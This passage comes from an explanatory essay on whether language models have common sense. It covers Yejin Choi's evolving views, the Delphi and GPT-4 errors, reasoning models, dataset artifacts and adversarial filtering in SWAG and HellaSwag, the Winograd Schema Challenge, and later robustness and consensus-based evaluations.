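Written knowledge also didn't prevent nonsensical errors. Delphi, a model from Choi's group, learned from 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments. Choi reported that it was right 80% to 92% of the time, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3 without this training, and took this as a sign that scale alone doesn't give a model human values. After the group put Delphi online, a user asked whether genocide was acceptable if it made the user very happy, and Delphi answered that it was.

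### After GPT-4

In 2022 Choi wrote that AI was narrow and brittle because it lacked common sense. In the 2024 interview with Quanta Magazine, she said that GPT-4 had acquired a great deal of common sense, more than she had ever seen in AI, but was still much easier to trip up than a person.

As evidence, Choi asked how long 30 items of laundry would take to dry in the sun if five items take five hours. ChatGPT said 30 hours. The error became well known and soon disappeared, so Choi reordered the wording, and GPT-4 got the new version wrong until that was fixed too. She then asked about a shirt that takes three hours and trousers that take five, and the multiplication error returned. A person who understands drying doesn't need to be taught each version separately. However, Choi was looking for versions that would fail, so her example has the same weakness as Marcus and Davis's prompts.

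She also pointed out that ChatGPT's training data probably included her lab's knowledge graph, which was on the internet. If so, its common sense didn't come entirely from text in which people leave the obvious unsaid. The graph's million or so short facts would still be a tiny part of that data.

Since then she has talked less about knowledge graphs and more about the cost of large models. In Stanford HAI's *Yejin Choi* (2025), an interview about joining the university, she called current models excessively large and expensive and said she wanted to work on small ones. When NeurIPS (2025), a leading AI conference, announced her December 2025 lecture, it quoted her as saying that scaling may have limits and that the best models still show "jagged intelligence", meaning that they do well on benchmarks but unevenly elsewhere. She spoke on the theme again in Toronto in April 2026.

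A Stanford profile from about the same time, Morrison's *Catalyzing Discovery*, gives the example of a cyclist crossing a bridge suspended above nails and broken glass. Leading AI systems have wrongly predicted that the cyclist would get a flat tire. Morrison reports Choi's view that such systems lack a working model of how the world behaves, rather than information. If that paraphrase is accurate, Choi has moved closer to Marcus's view since 2020, when she wanted to give COMET better surface patterns.

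She now also has a financial stake in the argument. She co-leads Noeri, a company that builds specialized AI systems for businesses. Its website, *The plural of intelligence*, contrasts these systems with a single superintelligence owned by a few. Dina (2026) reported in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* that investors backed the company in November 2026.

### Do reasoning models prove her right?

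Models that reason at length before answering do roughly what Choi called for in 2023, and some evidence suggests that this helps with common sense. With reasoning switched off, all four of the OpenAI models that chorrocks compared failed the car wash question, so newer training hadn't fixed the error on its own. But that is only one question, and SimpleBench results suggest that reasoning isn't enough by itself. OpenAI's o1-preview reasoned at length, yet it scored only about half as high as Claude Fable did two years later. Something else must have improved, whether the models' size, their training or the quality of their reasoning.

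Choi is cautious about what this training adds. Reasoning models learn largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the patterns that produced the successful ones. According to an attendee's notes on her lecture *Invited Talk*, she described evidence that a model's first answer is right more often after such training, but that the chance that at least one of many attempts is right may fall. That would mean the model had become better at selecting answers it could already produce. If so, much of a reasoning model's common sense would come from its earlier training on text, which is closer to the scaling view than to Choi's original position.

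Results from reasoning models support Choi's view that thinking at the time of answering helps, but they weaken her case that large models need a separate supply of written common sense. They leave her hopes for small models largely untested. The TWIML AI Podcast's *The Evolution of Reasoning in Small Language Models with Yejin Choi* (2026) describes her team's work on rewarding models for "thinking" before they predict the next word and on generating varied math problems for training, but it describes no test of everyday knowledge. The smallest Claude model did well on BrainBench, which is encouraging for small models, but it was built by Anthropic, a company, so its result doesn't test Choi's 2023 claim that universities could compete.

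## Whether the benchmark gains reflect understanding or flaws in the tests

A language model can answer a benchmark question correctly without the knowledge that the question's writers wanted to test. One reason is dataset artifacts, which are accidental patterns that give away the right answer. For example, one wrong ending in HellaSwag, about changing a car seat, finishes "if you use vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". Anyone can reject it without seeing the question. If enough wrong endings are like this, a system can score well just by avoiding clumsy text.

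### How SWAG tried to remove artifacts

Zellers and colleagues expected this problem when they made SWAG. Their solution was adversarial filtering, which means building a benchmark by keeping only the wrong answers that fool a chosen set of models. A language model wrote 1,023 possible endings for each video caption. The researchers assigned nine of these to each question and then repeated four steps:

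1. Split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the first group to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the second group, find the machine-written endings that the classifier rates below the real one. These are too easy.
4. Replace two of the easy endings in each question with others from the pool that the classifier rates as more realistic.

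The classifier's accuracy started at about 60% and fell close to chance. Online workers then removed gibberish and any machine-written endings that were as good as the real one.

This filtering protects a benchmark only against models like those in the filter. SWAG's filter combined four simple models that used features such as the length of an ending, its vocabulary and the order of its common words. BERT could detect subtler differences. In the HellaSwag paper, Zellers and colleagues fine-tuned and tested BERT on versions of SWAG with parts missing or scrambled.

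| What BERT saw | Score on SWAG |
|---|---|
| Question and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with their words shuffled | 60.4% |
| Guessing | 25% |

With no question and the words out of order, BERT still did slightly better than the best earlier system had done on the intact test. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018) reported a similar experiment, in which BERT's score fell from 80.9% to 70.0% without the question. In both experiments, BERT kept about four-fifths of its lead over guessing.

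A stronger filter alone wouldn't have made SWAG hard for BERT. When Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy on SWAG's machine-written endings never fell below about 75%, because too few of those endings were convincing. With endings written by GPT, its accuracy fell below 30%.

HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. It also added how-to articles from WikiHow, with endings two sentences long, which gave people enough text to notice the nonsense while BERT still often missed it. On the video captions, people scored only 60% at first, and the researchers raised that to 94% by replacing realistic wrong endings over several rounds.

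BERT's low score on HellaSwag was partly a result of using BERT to filter the questions. The score therefore doesn't prove that BERT lacked common sense, any more than its SWAG score proved that it had it. Comparing scores within HellaSwag is fairer, because all the questions went through the same filter. BERT scored 49.7% on the kinds of activity it had seen in fine-tuning and 45.0% on new kinds, so some of what it learned didn't carry over.

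### Answering HellaSwag without the question

GPT is now far behind current models, and many of the wrong endings that fooled BERT in 2019 are no longer convincing. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis et al., 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set, and compared a sample of its judgments with human annotators' judgments. The paper found utterly implausible wrong answers in 85.1% of the questions. Wrong options contained grammar mistakes or typos in 68.6% of questions, compared with 24.1% for the right option.

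The researchers then removed the question text and tested ten models on the endings alone. On average, about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. One of the models was Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers computed the average log-probability that Qwen gave to the words in each ending and took the highest-scoring ending as its answer.

| Qwen's answers | Share of questions |
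|---|---|
| Right with and without the question | 60% |
| Right only with the question | 24% |
| Right only without the question | 2% |
| Same wrong answer both times | 12% |
| Two different wrong answers | 3% |

Qwen was therefore right 84% of the time with the question and 62% of the time without it, compared with 25% for guessing. Using the earlier formula to correct for guessing, 62% corresponds to knowing the answer to about half the questions from the endings alone.

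A test is a poor measure of common sense if a model can solve half of it without the questions. But this doesn't show how Qwen answers when it has the question. Chizhov and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the question plays no decisive role in the 68% of cases where the answer is the same whether or not Qwen sees the question. A person who can pick the one sensible ending over three garbled ones will also give the same answer both times, and may still use the question when it is there. Qwen clearly used the question in some cases. With only the endings, it got about 39% of the test wrong, and it got roughly six in ten of those right when it also had the question.

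Rejecting an ending without seeing the question can also take common sense. When they made SWAG, Zellers and colleagues gave the example of riding a horse using a hose. That is unlikely in any context, but recognizing this takes some knowledge of horses and hoses. A model's score on the endings alone therefore reflects some real knowledge as well as artifacts.

Another possible explanation is contamination, where test questions or their answers were in the text a model trained on. Chizhov and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, because models often repeated their wrong answers too, and a model that had memorized the answer key wouldn't do that. This argument works well for Pythia, a weak model that repeated a wrong answer on 39% of questions and a right one on 32%. It works less well for Qwen, which repeated far more right answers than wrong ones. Because WikiHow is public, a model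 may also have seen an article's real ending without seeing the benchmark.

### Models that never practiced on the test

UNICORN's fine-tuning could have taught it what HellaSwag's wrong endings look like. GPT-3 wasn't fine-tuned on HellaSwag, so it can't have learned artifacts from the training set, but test questions in its pretraining data and wrong answers that were easy to rule out could still have raised its scores.

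The options-only tests in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* help separate these explanations, because DeepMind had not fine-tuned Gopher on the benchmarks and had removed training documents that overlapped heavily with them. The table gives Gopher's scores.

| Question set | Guessing | Options only | Full question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% |
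| PIQA | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% |
| Social IQa | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% |

On PIQA, seeing the goal added only 7.3 points. On WinoGrande and Social IQa, the options alone revealed almost nothing about the right answer, so flawed options can't explain why Gopher did much better than chance. Its scores on those two tests are good evidence that a model can learn something useful about everyday situations from ordinary text, although both are well below human performance.

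The earlier finding that including the question helps larger models more supports the same conclusion. On HellaSwag, it raised the smallest model's score by 2.2 points and Gopher's by 22.1.

The same paper gives a reason to distrust small differences between published scores. The researchers raised a 7-billion-parameter model's HellaSwag score from 50.8% to 70.5% by changing only the question format and the way they computed the model's choice.

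### The defeat of the Winograd schemas

WinoGrande is a large-scale test modeled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that refers to something different when one word changes. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if the last word is "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Levesque's test uses one version of each sentence, chosen at random, so a simple rule such as picking the nearest noun works only half the time.

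Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern expected that a computer would need common sense to answer these pronoun questions. At first the results fit that view. The best of six systems in a 2016 contest got 58% on a preliminary round of 60 questions. But by November 2019, a fine-tuned language model had reached 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences.

Morgenstern told Communications of the ACM that she and her colleagues had believed a system would need commonsense reasoning to work out the pronouns. "This is not the case," she said. She had come to think that large collections of text contain the statistical information needed. She granted that this information reflects part of common sense, but said the systems clearly lacked common sense itself, which would also let them connect ideas that are far apart in a text or that nobody has written down.

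Davis and Morgenstern later reviewed the episode in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2022), written with Gary Marcus and Vid Kocijan, who had built the first system to do much better than chance. They concede that some of the schemas were flawed. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. Roofs and repairs often appear together in text, so a system can choose the right answer by word association alone. Trichelair and colleagues had identified 37 such sentences. The larger version of GPT-2 they tested got 92% of these right, but only 66% of the others.

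Those flaws can't account for a score of 90%, because a system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would average only 57%.

Kocijan and colleagues put more weight on a mistake in their own reasoning. People use what they know about trophies and suitcases to interpret the sentence, so the designers assumed that a computer would have to do the same. They also point out that a few hundred sentences cover little of common sense; only one schema, for instance, deals with what people know about each other's beliefs. They cite other researchers' experiments in which scores dropped significantly after corrections for lenient scoring, remaining artifacts and knowledge leaked from training data. Those experiments covered only models trained on labeled examples.

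Some warnings about the challenge came long before any system succeeded at it, so it wouldn't be entirely fair for a believer in scaling to object that critics changed the standard after systems met it. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce clever techniques for solving it without any progress on understanding. Still, the retrospective doesn't show that the successful systems lacked the knowledge behind the schemas. Its evidence for a lack of common sense is mostly mistakes that language models made on other tasks. Success on the schemas turned out to be weak evidence of common sense, but it doesn't suggest that a system lacks it.

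### What happens when the questions change

Researchers can learn more by asking about the same piece of knowledge in several ways. *RICA* (Zhou, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) did this with invented words, so that a model couldn't rely on remembered facts about particular objects. In one item, a prindag is lighter than a fluberg, and the model must decide whether the prindag should float more or less. Other items reword a single principle. For example, if A is smaller than B, A is more likely to fit into B and also less likely to contain B.

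According to the paper's acknowledgments, Machine Common Sense partly funded this work, so DARPA helped pay for a test of the kind of model that was meeting its targets. Without fine-tuning, all five models, including BERT and GPT-2, were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The majority answer among people was right 91.7% of the time. The models tended to choose words such as "more" and "easier" whether or not they were right, probably because such words are about five times as common in text as their opposites. The invented words in the test didn't cause the low scores, since ordinary names gave similar results.

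Fine-tuning brought the best models close to 90% on statements that a program had generated and people had verified. On statements that people had reworded by hand, the models stayed near 50%, even when the researchers gave one of them 80,000 training examples. This is strong evidence that these models had learned the form of the training statements and little of the principles behind them. Ke Shen, also at the University of Southern California, found a similar problem with RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT. Its performance dropped significantly on commonsense benchmarks other than the one it had trained on, according to *Does AI understand common sense?* (Lee, 2024).

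All of these models are small and old. *HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 41 newer ones, the latest from 2024. The researchers wrote seven variants of each of 1,600 questions in English and Chinese. Some variants reword the question, put its sentences out of order or ask for the cause of an event. Others change the situation so that a different ending is right, or remove information so that none of the original options fits.

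GPT-4o scored 90.0% on the original questions and 76.1% on the variants. People scored 96.0% and 96.9%, so the variants weren't harder for them. Rewording alone had little effect on the models' scores, which suggests that they hadn't simply memorized the exact text of the questions.

The models did worst on questions with negation. In one, a woman grasps a barbell and the model must choose what she "will not" do next. The models averaged 9% on such questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, so they must have been systematically choosing a wrong option. That option was most likely the original right answer, which was still on the list, and a system that understood the situation and the word "not" wouldn't choose it.

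Part of that failure may come from the test format. The expected answer in the barbell question is that the woman will not swing and land in her own arms, which is a strange way to finish the sentence. For the open models, the researchers took the most probable ending as the answer and never explained that they wanted the least plausible event. When they showed these models three solved examples and had them reason step by step in English, average accuracy on all seven variants rose from about 45% to 65%. The models had more usable knowledge than the first method showed, but they still didn't apply it as reliably as people did. The rising BrainBench scores suggest that newer models may do better.

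### Can there be one right answer?

HellaSwag is one of many commonsense benchmarks with poor questions. According to Chizhov and colleagues, Davis's 2023 survey of more than 100 such benchmarks found widespread quality problems. Their own audit of HellaSwag found that 8.0% of questions had more than one correct option and 1.1% had a better answer than the official one.

A deeper objection is that people may not agree on what common sense is. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) surveyed 2,046 people about 4,407 statements, each rated by about 23 people. Participants said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most others would. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up." The researchers argue that a high score on an ordinary benchmark shows only that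 a model's answers match those of the people who wrote the answer key.

One proposed score uses no answer key. It is the geometric mean, √(*ca*), of how often a person or model agrees with the majority (*c*) and how often they correctly predict the majority's view (*a*). On this score, 25 of the 35 language models fell below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, ranked above 64.5% of the participants. Claude 3 Opus ranked above only about a third of them, so a model's general ability did not reliably predict its score.

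This objection is less damaging to the benchmarks in DARPA's program than it may seem. If common sense is what nearly all adults know, a saying that divides people almost evenly isn't part of it. HellaSwag also kept the questions on which workers agreed most, and people scored 95.6% on them by majority vote. Most importantly, mistakes and disputes in an answer key usually lower the score of a system that knows the right answers, so they can't explain why scores rose so high. But they make small differences between high scores hard to interpret. UNICORN finished 1.7 points behind people on HellaSwag, a gap much smaller than the share of questions with more than one correct option.
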